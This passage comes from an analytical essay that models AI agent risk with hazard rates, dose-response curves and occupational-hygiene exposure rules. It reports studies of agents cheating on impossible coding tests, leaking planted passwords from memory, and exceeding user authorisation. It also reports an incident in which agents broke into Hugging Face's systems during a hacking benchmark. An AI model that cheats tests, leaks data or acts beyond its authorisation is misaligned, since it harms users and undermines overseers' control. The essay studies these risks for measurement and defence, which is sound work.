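Let r = s + g + e be the total probability that the run ends at a given attempt. The probability of an out-of-scope effect within K attempts, which statisticians call its cumulative incidence, is

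F(K) = e₁ + e₂(1 − r₁) + e₃(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + ..., up to attempt K

Each term is the probability that the run is still going multiplied by the probability that it then ends in an out-of-scope effect. If the probabilities are constant, the formula simplifies to

F(K) = (e ÷ r) × [1 − (1 − r)^K]

Bouke gives an example with ten attempts and no safe stopping. If s and e are both 0.01, F(10) is 0.091 (Bouke's text has 0.092). If they are both 0.10, F(10) is 0.446. In both cases the agent is equally likely to complete the task or go out of scope, so F would be 0.5 with an unlimited budget. The values differ at ten attempts because most runs at the lower rates are still unfinished. The ratio of completions to out-of-scope effects is therefore not enough to describe an agent's risk.

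Ignoring the other endings can overstate the risk. With e at 0.10 and no other way for a run to end, the probability after ten attempts would be 65% instead of 45%.

Safe stopping matters most when the agent can't complete the task. Suppose s is zero and e is 0.01. If the agent never stops, the probability of an out-of-scope effect is 9.6% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. A 4% chance of stopping safely at each attempt reduces the 10-attempt figure only slightly, to 8.0%, but reduces the 100-attempt figure by about two thirds, to 20%.

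Some evidence suggests that giving agents a way to stop helps. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When GPT-5 could flag a task for human review, its cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The published figures don't show whether it stopped more often or tried to cheat less, because the benchmark didn't record stopping as a separate outcome. Bouke's audit found that few evaluations record enough to distinguish these explanations.

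The model describes one agent at a time. The same formula can also give the largest budget that keeps F below a chosen level, but only if the rates stay constant.

### Is the hazard rate constant?

A constant rate would make testing much easier, because a developer could measure it on short runs and use it to calculate the risk of long ones. This calculation will overstate the risk of long runs if the rate falls during a run, and understate it if the rate rises.

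The best evidence comes from studies of task failure, so the "event" here is a failed task, not a harmful action. METR, a research organisation, tests AI agents on tasks for which it has measured or estimated human completion times, and reports the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant hazard rate per minute of human time fitted METR's results on 170 tasks fairly well. A constant rate would give each agent a half-life, so an agent that succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

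Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that an agent fails if it gets any of them wrong. If the hazard rate is constant throughout a task, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its half-life, the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, METR had measured these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict, with a success rate above 20% at 12 hours instead of about 6%.

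Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The probability of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k)

where c sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result and wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

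The difference is large when high reliability is required. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of all ten-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to about nine minutes. With k at 0.6, that limit would be about 31 seconds. But METR's log-logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull and, according to Ord, gives a 99% limit about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that these limits are deeply uncertain. Hamilton also cautioned that the longer tasks in METR's set tend to be harder, so one can't separate the effects of length and difficulty using this data.

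### How a mixture of tasks can mimic a falling rate

A rate can appear to fall even if it never changes within any task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant hazard rate of 1% per step, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 10%. The hard tasks fail sooner, so the ones still going are increasingly easy:

| Steps completed | Share of surviving runs on hard tasks | Hazard rate at the next step, all tasks together |
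|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 30 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 60 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Medical statisticians know this effect well. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) illustrates it with patients who differ in an undiscovered genetic risk factor, and warns against treating a group's rate as the rate for each person in it. Ord mentioned in a footnote to the 2025 paper that the effect might also occur in AI tasks.

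Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if tasks can differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve fitted to METR's data with k below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard rate within each task. The fitted value is only a lower limit on the k that applies within tasks. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since even a perfectly measured curve has this ambiguity.

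Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information, because agreement between runs shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at every one-hour task, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it instead always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, its overall success rate is the same, but two runs will both succeed half the time. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard rate implies that the chance of succeeding twice at a task of length t equals the chance of succeeding once at a task of length 2t.

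Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no falling rate in any of the main analyses and a rising rate in some. In METR's newer release, the confidence interval indicated a rising rate for 9 of the 10 leading models in the basic analysis, but for none when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

These results depend on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps as a complete task. Zhao tested it in four preregistered experiments, each with 100 new problems. Each model received a starting number and two lists, and had to calculate a chain of values, each depending on the one before. The first 24 steps of a 48-step problem were identical to a 24-step problem. Each model attempted each problem eight times at each length.

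| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Drop in accuracy on the shared first steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 15.5 points |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 14.0 points |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 steps | 31.5 points |

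Zhao ran the replication with two settings, so it appears twice. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended at step 24, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. In the replication with recommended settings, the failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% at the end of a short problem and 13.4% in the middle of a long one.

Longer lists in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B, though they added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, they caused about half of it. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new problem, its error rate returned to roughly what it was on a short problem.

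The prefix assumption therefore failed in every experiment, and a test that records only success or failure at the end of each task usually can't detect this. Zhao's evidence comes from two fairly small models and one kind of arithmetic, not from agents using tools, so the size of the effect may be very different elsewhere. The evidence still undermines the plan of measuring a rate on short runs and applying it to long ones, because the early steps of a long run may be riskier than those of a short run.

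### Task failure and harm

An agent can fail without doing harm by giving up on a task, so its hazard rate for harm can't be calculated from the half-life of its success. There is also little reason to expect the rates of failure and harm to change in the same way during a run. The chance of failing may depend on how many subtasks remain, whereas the chance of deleting the wrong data depends on which commands the agent is running.

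*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports when unsafe behaviour began in 170 unsafe runs by 12 models. In 93 of them (55%), the first unsafe decision or tool call came within the agent's first two turns. We can't tell from this whether the hazard rate falls over time, because calculating it requires the number of runs that were still safe at each turn, and the analysis covers only runs that became unsafe. The early concentration could also come from a mixture of scenarios, some of which present the temptation immediately.

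## What curve connects exposure to harm

Unlike a hazard rate, a dose cannot be converted into a probability of harm without a dose-response curve. Depending on the curve's shape, a run with 40 capability-steps of unneeded access may be twice as likely to cause harm as a run with 20, four times as likely, or no more likely.

### Four curves through the same data

A threshold curve stays at zero until the dose reaches a certain level. Liver damage from paracetamol roughly follows this curve. The liver turns a small part of each dose into a toxic by-product and neutralises it with a compound called glutathione, so serious damage begins only when the glutathione runs low.

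A linear no-threshold curve rises from zero in a straight line, so half the dose carries half the risk. Radiation regulators use this curve to estimate cancer risk.

A sigmoid curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and then leveling off. Deaths from acute radiation sickness follow a curve like this. Without treatment, few people die after a whole-body dose of 1 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation energy), about half die after 4 grays, and nearly all die after 8. Other kinds of radiation harm follow different curves. An idle database credential might likewise have one curve for accidental deletions and another for leaks.

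A saturating curve rises fastest at low doses and then flattens. Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC, causes a rare liver cancer after liver enzymes convert it into a substance that damages DNA. The enzymes can convert only a limited amount at a time, and in rat experiments the tumour rate levelled off at high concentrations.

High-dose data often can't tell these shapes apart. Suppose researchers give 100 animals a dose of 80 and another 100 animals a dose of 100, and find harm in 16 and 20 of them. Here are four curves that all predict 20% harm at a dose of 100:

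Threshold: P = 0.0025 × (d − 20), or zero below a dose of 20

Linear no-threshold: P = 0.002 × d

Sigmoid: P = d² ÷ (d² + 40,000)

Saturating: P = 0.25 × d ÷ (d + 25)

| Dose | Threshold | Linear no-threshold | Sigmoid | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 80 | 15% | 16% | 13.8% | 19% |
| 10 | 0% | 2% | 0.25% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.0025% | 0.96% |

With 100 animals, the 95% confidence interval around a result of 16% runs from about 9% to 25%, so all four curves fit. But for a million people who each receive a dose of 1, the threshold curve predicts no cases of harm, the sigmoid curve 25, the linear curve 2,000 and the saturating curve about 9,600.

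The shape of the curve also determines whether it makes sense to add up doses from separate runs. A developer who reports only the total dose is assuming that the curve is a straight line through zero. Suppose an agent can take a dose of 100 in a single run or a dose of 10 in each of ten runs. On the linear curve, the expected number of harmful runs is 0.2 either way. Splitting the dose reduces that number to 0.025 on the sigmoid curve and to zero on the threshold curve, but raises it to 0.71 on the saturating curve.

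### The dispute over low doses of radiation

The best-known argument about dose-response curves is about the linear no-threshold model for radiation and cancer. By a common estimate, a dose of 1 sievert (a unit that adjusts grays for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches) adds about 5 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer. Under the linear model, 10 millisieverts, about the dose from an abdominal CT scan, would add 0.05 points.

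Roughly 20% of people die of cancer without the dose. If the dose raised that to 20.05%, researchers would need to follow about 10 million people who received it and another 10 million who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, a tiny difference in smoking between the groups could hide the effect or create a false one.

Supporters of the model point out that a single particle can damage a cell's DNA, that cells sometimes repair it wrongly, and that cancer among atomic bomb survivors rose roughly in line with dose. Critics reply that the survivors received their doses almost instantly, whereas a worker's cells have years to repair the damage from the same total. They also argue that assuming a straight line leads to heavy spending on doses too small to matter. Some think there is a threshold, and others think small doses are beneficial.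 The true curve could also lie above the line at low doses, as a saturating curve does.

The shape of the curve matters in practice because of a rule called ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable". According to Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, nuclear operators have to keep doses below fixed limits and also keep trying to reduce them further. The US limit for workers is 5 rem, or 50 millisieverts, a year. If the linear model is right, a worker who receives 25 millisieverts has half the added risk of one who receives 50, so reducing doses below the limit prevents some cancers. It would not prevent any if radiation caused harm only above a threshold higher than 50 millisieverts.

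In August 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defended the linear no-threshold model when it denied three petitions against it in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation*. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider both the model and the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). According to the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, the order claims that they "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". It gives the example of requiring nuclear plants to protect people against radiation below natural levels.

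Unnamed sources in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) said a draft rule would drop both ALARA and the linear model. The proposal the commission published in July 2026 would remove ALARA but only narrow the use of the linear model, and it would keep the dose limits for workers and the public, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that the proposal would also raise the dose limits for effluent.

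McDermott reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA and that the commission expected to finalise its own rule within months. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering safety standards. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the change would greatly weaken protection, and notes that the commission had confirmed the science behind the linear model. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, supports keeping the model but has concerns about other parts of the proposal.

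Regulators can keep the linear model and drop ALARA without contradiction. The model estimates how much harm a small dose does, and regulators still have to decide how much to spend on avoiding that harm.

### Intensity against duration

A dose-response curve needs a single number for dose, so somebody has to decide how to combine intensity and duration. A sum of ppm-hours multiplies them, in line with Haber's rule. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War, found that the concentration needed to kill an animal, multiplied by the time it took, was roughly constant:

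C × t = k

Haber's rule fails for many gases because a short, intense exposure does more damage than a long, weak one with the same product. In 1986, Wil ten Berge and colleagues proposed a more general version:

Cⁿ × t = k

If n is 1, this is Haber's rule. If n is above 1, concentration counts for more than time. Ten Berge and colleagues found values of n from about 0.8 to 3.5 for different gases, with ammonia at about 2.

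| Exposure | C × t | C² × t |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes at intensity 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 minutes at intensity 6 | 60 | 360 |

With n = 2, ten minutes at intensity 6 produces six times the toxic load of an hour at intensity 1, although Haber's rule treats the two exposures as equal. Deaths depend on the toxic load through a dose-response curve, usually a sigmoid, so they don't necessarily increase sixfold.

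The exponent also changes the limits for short exposures, as the exchange rate does for noise limits. If intensity 1 is acceptable for an hour, Haber's rule allows intensity 6 for ten minutes, while n = 2 allows only √6, or about 2.4.

Capability-step exposure assumes that the exponent n is 1. With n = 2, holding ten unneeded permissions for one step would score 100, while holding one for ten steps would score 10. A higher exponent might be right if permissions are dangerous in combination, for instance when an agent can both read private files and send email.

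Testers could estimate n by varying the number of idle permissions and the length of the run separately, then comparing the effects on harm. They would need to record the number of idle permissions at each step, because an average hides the peaks, which matter most when n is above 1. For example, ten idle permissions for one step and none for the next nine average one per step. If n is 2, the load is 100, but calculating it from the average would give 10.

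### A day, a month or several years

A dose also needs a period. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, show why with an invented company where three workers share three jobs involving toxic substances. Each worker does one job a day for a 30-day month. A worker's daily dose depends on the job's toxicity and the worker's skill, plus some random variation. Without that variation, the doses would be:

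| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (most skilled) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (least skilled) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Mertens and colleagues used a sigmoid curve centred on 25 for a single day's dose and another centred on 400 for a month's total. They then trained a separate program for each timescale to protect the workers.

The program based only on daily doses mostly left each worker on the job that matched their skill. Typical daily doses were 17.5, 10 and 8, all below 25, but worker 1 accumulated about 525 over the month, well above 400. The program based on monthly totals rotated the workers and kept all three totals close to 400, which meant exceeding 25 on some days.

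A third program applied the monthly curve to each worker's average total over many months. It rotated workers 1 and 2 to keep them below 400 and let worker 3 exceed it. A fourth program, which combined all three timescales, gave worker 3 the worst job even more often. Mertens and colleagues don't recommend this in practice. They conclude that such a company needs more workers or better protection.

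The program sacrifices worker 3 because the sigmoid curve is flat at the top. Once a worker's total is far above 400, a further increase barely changes the score, so the program can protect the other two workers with almost no penalty. Keeping all three workers at 400 scores 1.5 out of 3 on the paper's monthly formula, while giving worker 3 the worst job every day scores about 1.95. The monthly program therefore missed the schedule that scores best on its own measure, and the difference between the monthly and long-run schedules may come from the training methods. The evidence for a conflict between the daily and monthly limits is stronger, because the conflict follows directly from worker 1's total of 525.

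Similarly, a developer who minimises total harm from an agent could leave one customer bearing most of the risk. Preventing this would require a limit for each exposed party as well as one on the total.

### Accumulated memory

The closest thing to a dose-response experiment for agents is the memory study by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, described earlier, which gave an agent the same requests after increasingly long work histories. They first showed why watching an agent over time would be misleading. They ran an email agent on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the US energy company, covering the 20 months up to August 2001, as the company approached collapse. Violations increased as the agent's memory grew, but they also increased for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. Keeping the requests fixed removes the effect of these changes in the emails.

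The researchers shuffled the history to test whether violations rose with longer histories because of the amount of material or its order. Violations still rose clearly in several designs when every interaction was in random order, although the violation rate fell substantially in one design that stores memories in a tree. For most designs, the amount seems to matter more than the order.

The material an agent retrieves, however, may be a better measure of dose than the length of its stored history. Toxicologists similarly distinguish the amount of a substance in the air from the amount that reaches an organ. The rates probably stayed low in the design that favours recent material because it rarely retrieves old notes. In another test, a monitor given only the request and the retrieved material caught 97% to 98% of violations before the agent replied, though with many false alarms.

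The measured rates are probably too high. An automated judge labelled the violations, and a person who checked 855 pairs of responses confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had traced to memory. The judge wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe responses written with memory, compared with 4.5% of those written without it, so its mistakes depend on whether the agent has a memory. If they also depend on how much the agent remembers, they could create a trend across history lengths, although Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that they raise the rates equally at every length.

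A second experiment measured leaks without a judge. The researchers planted unique strings as passwords on two platforms where agents keep notes in text files, then checked whether the strings appeared in the agents' replies, files or logs. Each agent attempted 20 software tasks with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of unrelated routine work in its memory. Leaks increased with the number of tokens in memory for all seven combinations of model and platform.

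The shape of the curve is much less certain than its direction. GPT-5.4's leak rate levelled off at 10% on one platform and reached 30% on the other. The first result looks like a saturating curve, but 10% of 20 tasks is only two tasks, so one more leak would change the curve's apparent shape.

### More turns

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* includes a test of longer conversations. In each turn, a simulated user pressures the agent, for example by asking it to skip a check, and the agent responds. The test ran 180 scenarios on five models, once with a four-turn limit and once with a ten-turn limit, and kept everything else the same. The overall share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%.

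The increase varied by type of failure. "Long-horizon instability" means that errors build up over many steps and the agent doesn't go back to fix them. "Objective drift" means that the agent gradually moves away from its original goal. The published percentages imply the numbers of scenarios in the table, and the last column gives the rate we would expect at ten turns if each group had a constant hazard rate per turn:

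| Type of failure | Scenarios | Unsafe, four-turn limit | Unsafe, ten-turn limit | Expected with a constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% | 92% |
| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% | 92% |
| 14 other categories | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% | 60% |

All three groups rose less than a constant rate predicts. One possible reason is that some runs finished before the tenth turn, so the turn limit overstates their exposure. Another is that the scenarios differ in difficulty, which can make a hazard rate appear to fall, just as a mixture of tasks can. Objective drift would fit this explanation if the models could resist the remaining scenarios indefinitely, but two points are too few to determine the shape of a curve.

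The samples are also small. The ten-turn limit produced six more unsafe runs for long-horizon instability and five more across the 14 other categories. Even if no scenario changed from unsafe to safe, an exact test on the paired results would give p-values of 0.03 and 0.06. In a separate check of 160 four-turn runs, human labels matched the automated judge's in only 78% of cases. The rise in long-horizon instability is therefore suggestive, and the smaller rise elsewhere could easily be chance.

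### More reasoning

Developers can set how much a model reasons before it acts, so reasoning effort is another possible measure of dose. The two studies of reasoning effort mentioned earlier seem to disagree.

The first comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The same agents built the unauthorised message board, using an internal software store. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing that participation rose from about zero at the lowest effort settings to about 7% at the highest.

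This looks like a threshold or the start of a sigmoid curve, but the settings are only ranked, like small, medium and large, so the distances between them are unknown. If the top setting allows far more reasoning than the one below it, the same results could lie on a straight line.

The second study, *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), found no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs. Xu and Wu gave two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, 14 office tasks that nobody could fully complete within the rules. In one task, the agent is supposed to set aside an invoice because it has no contract, but a tool reserved for managers would push the invoice through. Half of the runs used low reasoning effort and half used maximum.

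Bouke explains the difference by saying that the office tasks were feasible and the software blocked the forbidden tools, so no violation could have occurred. Xu and Wu's description doesn't support this, because they say that the target was out of reach within the rules and that the forbidden tool would have reached it. However, their program counted only calls that the software accepted, so a rejected attempt would not appear in the results.

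Both findings can still be true, because the agents faced different situations. The office agents could set the item aside, which counted as the correct answer. The hacking agents often had no way to succeed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be highly persistent, and says its models rarely gave up.

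The amount of reasoning probably differed greatly too. At maximum effort, the median office run used 408 reasoning tokens with Terra and about 465 with Sol, which is a few hundred words. OpenAI gave some of its hacking agents far more reasoning than its public products allow. Both of Xu and Wu's settings may therefore correspond to the flat, low end of OpenAI's chart. This is a reason to measure reasoning in tokens, since an agent set to "maximum" effort may still reason very little.

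Finding zero violations also doesn't rule out a small effect. Combining all 420 runs at maximum effort gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.7% on the violation rate for these tasks. But the temptation was strongest in only 30 runs, where the agent could still use the forbidden tool when it received a message that the tool would count towards its target. Zero violations in 30 runs gives an upper bound of 9.5%, which is higher than the 7% in OpenAI's chart.

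*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using tasks where violations are common. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum, but the agent also posts a reply from the user's account. The researchers ran 286 tasks with four models, three kinds of agent software and two effort settings, for a total of 6,864 runs. They left the forbidden actions technically possible and always provided a permitted way to finish.

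Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. With 3,432 runs at each setting, an average difference of more than about two percentage points would probably have shown up. But the effect varied between models, so a single curve for "reasoning effort" would be wrong for at least some of them. The lowest rate of any combination (10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol) and the highest (26.6%, for GLM 5.3) both came from high effort with the same agent software.

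Whether the agent asked the user a question made more difference. Agents that asked one before completing the task exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The researchers did not assign which agents would ask, so the rates may differ because more careful agents asked more often.

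## When order, interaction and recovery defeat a simple sum

A dose is a sum, so the order of its parts doesn't affect it. If an agent reads a confidential file and then emails a supplier, the email could leak the file's contents, which couldn't happen if the agent sent the email before reading the file. Both runs contain the same two steps, so they get the same risk score if each kind of step has a fixed score and the scores are added up. People who hold the fourth view conclude that a measure has to track the agent's state and the sequence of steps that led to it.

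A simple sum also fails for some substances in occupational hygiene, so hygienists add up exposures only under certain conditions and treat mixtures, sudden peaks and substances that the body clears as special cases.

### Mixtures

Many workers breathe several substances at once. OSHA's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations, divides the concentration of each substance by its own limit and requires the ratios to add up to no more than 1:

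C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + ... + Cₙ/Lₙ ≤ 1

In OSHA's example, a worker breathes 500 ppm of a substance with a limit of 1,000 ppm, along with 45 ppm and 40 ppm of two others, each with a limit of 200 ppm. The ratios are 0.5, 0.225 and 0.2, and their sum is 0.925, so the exposure is acceptable. If the 45 ppm rose to 65 ppm, the sum would be 1.025 and the exposure would break the rule, even though each substance was still well below its own limit.

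Adding the ratios makes sense if the substances harm the same organ by the same mechanism, because each then behaves like a stronger or weaker version of the others. Toxicologists call this assumption dose addition. OSHA applies the formula to every mixture, but the association of hygienists that publishes the threshold limit values recommends it only for substances that act on the same organ system. When the effects are independent, the association compares each substance with its own limit, so only the highest ratio matters. In OSHA's example, the result would be 0.5 instead of 0.925.

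Toxicologists also have a formula for substances that act independently. As Cedergreen (2014), in *Quantifying Synergy*, explains, the chance of surviving two such substances is the chance of surviving the first multiplied by the chance of surviving the second. If one would kill 10% of animals and the other 20%, together they would kill

1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.2) = 28%

This has the same form as the formula that converts an agent's hazard rates into a probability of harm.

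The two assumptions can give different answers at low doses. Suppose a worker is exposed to ten substances, each harmless below some threshold, and receives a fifth of the threshold dose of each. Under independent action the worker is safe, because every dose is below its threshold, but under dose addition the worker has received twice the threshold dose. An agent's idle permissions could follow either pattern. The risks from read access to ten customer databases might add up like doses of ten similar solvents, whereas the risks from calendar access and printer access are probably independent.

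Neither formula allows for synergy, where substances together do more harm than their separate effects predict. Under South African guidance published by acts.co.za, hygienists should look for synergy first and use the sum of ratios only if the effects are additive. According to the guidance, synergy is much less common than other patterns but the most serious.

Cedergreen's review supports the claim that synergy is uncommon. Cedergreen counted a mixture as synergistic if the concentration that produced an effect was less than half of what dose addition predicted. By this standard, 7% of pesticide pairs were synergistic, as were 26% of pairs of antifouling chemicals, which keep organisms from growing on boats. The predicted concentration was rarely more than ten times the observed one. These percentages probably overstate how common synergy is, because researchers often test mixtures they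 suspect of being synergistic.

Synergy was also concentrated in a few groups of substances. In animals and microorganisms, 69 of the 73 synergistic pesticide mixtures contained either an azole fungicide or an insecticide that blocks a nerve enzyme. Both groups can disable a defence by interfering with how an organism breaks down other chemicals, which makes those chemicals more dangerous. Similarly, an agent that switches off a backup may cause no harm until a later step deletes the data. If dangerous combinations of steps are also concentrated in a few types, testers could look for those types instead of testing every possible pair.

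### Asbestos and smoking

The best-known example of synergy comes from US insulation workers. A table that VCU, a university in Virginia, reproduces gives their lung cancer death rates alongside those of men without asbestos exposure:

| | Deaths per 100,000 man-years | Compared with neither exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11 | 1 |
| Asbestos only | 58 | 5.2 times |
| Smoking only | 123 | 10.9 times |
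| Both | 602 | 53.2 times |

Asbestos alone adds 47 deaths to the baseline of 11, and smoking alone adds about 112. Men with both exposures had a rate of 602, not the roughly 170 expected if the risks were additive. Multiplying the two ratios gives 5.2 × 10.9, or about 57 times the baseline, which is much closer to the observed 53.

*Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* divides the figure of 53 into 1 for the baseline, 4 for asbestos, 10 for smoking and 38 for the interaction. It says nobody can divide the 38 between the two exposures, because it exists only when both are present. The same is true of a leak that requires an agent to read a file and then send an email. A developer can record the leak at the email step, but that doesn't mean the email caused all of the risk.

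Later evidence suggests a smaller interaction. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues, 2015) pooled ten studies that compared people with lung cancer to people without it. The odds of lung cancer were 1.70 times the baseline for asbestos alone, 5.65 times for smoking alone and 8.70 times for both. The separate effects would predict 6.35 if added and 9.6 if multiplied. In seven studies that followed workers over time, the combined effect was only slightly more than additive. The definitions of "exposed" and "smoker" varied widely between studies, which may explain some of the difference.

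The interaction may also depend on the condition of the worker's lungs. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes an analysis of North American insulators in which smoking and asbestos had roughly additive effects, except in workers with asbestosis, lung scarring caused by asbestos. In those workers the combined effect was more than additive.

One possible mechanism is that smoke makes it harder for the lungs to remove fibres. One study found about 6 times as much of one type of asbestos in smokers' airway tissue as in non-smokers', and about 50 times as much of another. Two workers who breathe the same air can therefore have very different amounts of asbestos in their airways.

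### Peaks that change the worker

Isocyanates, a group of chemicals used to make foams and paints, can sensitise a worker's immune system. *Occupational diisocyanate asthma of a female professional driver* describes a driver who became sensitised after several accidental high exposures rather than prolonged low-level exposure. Few such cases appear in the literature, according to the paper. Once a worker is sensitised, even an extremely low concentration can trigger asthma, and the worker usually can't continue in a job with any exposure.

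The European Union limits these chemicals to 6 micrograms of their reactive group per cubic metre of air (µg/m³) averaged over eight hours, and 12 µg/m³ averaged over 15 minutes (AIHA, 2024). Higher limits of 10 and 20 µg/m³ apply until 2028 (EUROGIP, 2024). A brief leak can exceed the 15-minute limit even when the average for the day stays below the eight-hour limit. The EU also says that scientists can't identify a level with no harmful effect, so the limits reduce the risk without removing it.

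Even two limits don't capture the effect of order. Suppose worker A is exposed to a bad leak on the first day of the month and then works at 2 µg/m³ for the rest of the month. Worker B works at 2 µg/m³ until the same leak happens on the last day. Their total dose and peak are the same, but if the leak sensitises them both, worker A may have asthma attacks all month, while worker B has no trouble until the end. Reporting both the sum and the peak of an agent's risk scores, as advised earlier, would also miss the effect of order.

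Loud impulses can also do more harm than steady noise with the same total energy. A gunshot or a heavy hammer blow can tear structures in the inner ear, whereas steady noise mostly wears out the cells there. A noise dose can't account for this difference, which is a good reason for OSHA's separate 140 dB limit on sudden noise.

### Clearance

The body also removes many substances over time. The simplest description, a one-compartment model, treats the body as a single tank from which a fixed fraction drains away in each period. If a substance has a half-life of h hours, the amount in the body after a new dose is

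B_new = B_old × 2^(−t/h) + dose

where t is the number of hours since the previous dose. Suppose a worker takes in 100 units once a day for 100 days:

| Half-life | Share left after 24 hours | Amount in the body after the 100th dose |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6% | 107 |
| 24 hours | 50% | 200 |
| 10 days | 93% | 1,492 |
| Never cleared | 100% | 10,000 |

A simple sum gives 10,000 in every row. It is right only for a substance that never leaves.

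Clearance also makes order matter. Suppose a substance has a half-life of 24 hours. A worker who receives a dose of 80 units and a dose of 20 a day later has 40 + 20 = 60 units in the body after the second dose, and never more than 80. A second worker who receives the same doses in the opposite order ends up with 10 + 80 = 90. If harm begins at 85 units, only the second worker is harmed.

A single-compartment model isn't enough for some substances. Lead accumulates in the bones and returns slowly to the blood, so a worker's blood can contain lead from exposure that ended long ago (IEU Monitoring, 2024). The EU therefore limits lead in the blood as well as in the air. Workers whose levels are high because of past exposure have regular medical checks and can keep working with lead if their levels are falling. A blood test measures the worker's current state directly, so there is no need to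 reconstruct years of exposure and estimate how much lead the body has cleared.

The effect of a substance can also persist after the substance has left the body. An isocyanate may be gone within days, but the worker remains sensitised. Anyone modelling recovery therefore has to specify whether they mean clearance of the substance or reversal of its effect.

### SafetyDrift

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks an agent's state to predict whether it is about to leak data. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches a database, reads customers' emails, saves the material to a file and sends it through an external email service. Each step looks reasonable, but the message contains raw customer data.

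After each step, SafetyDrift records three things:

- the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far (none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials)
- the most powerful type of tool it has used so far (read-only, file writing, code execution or network)
- whether its actions are fully reversible, partially reversible or irreversible

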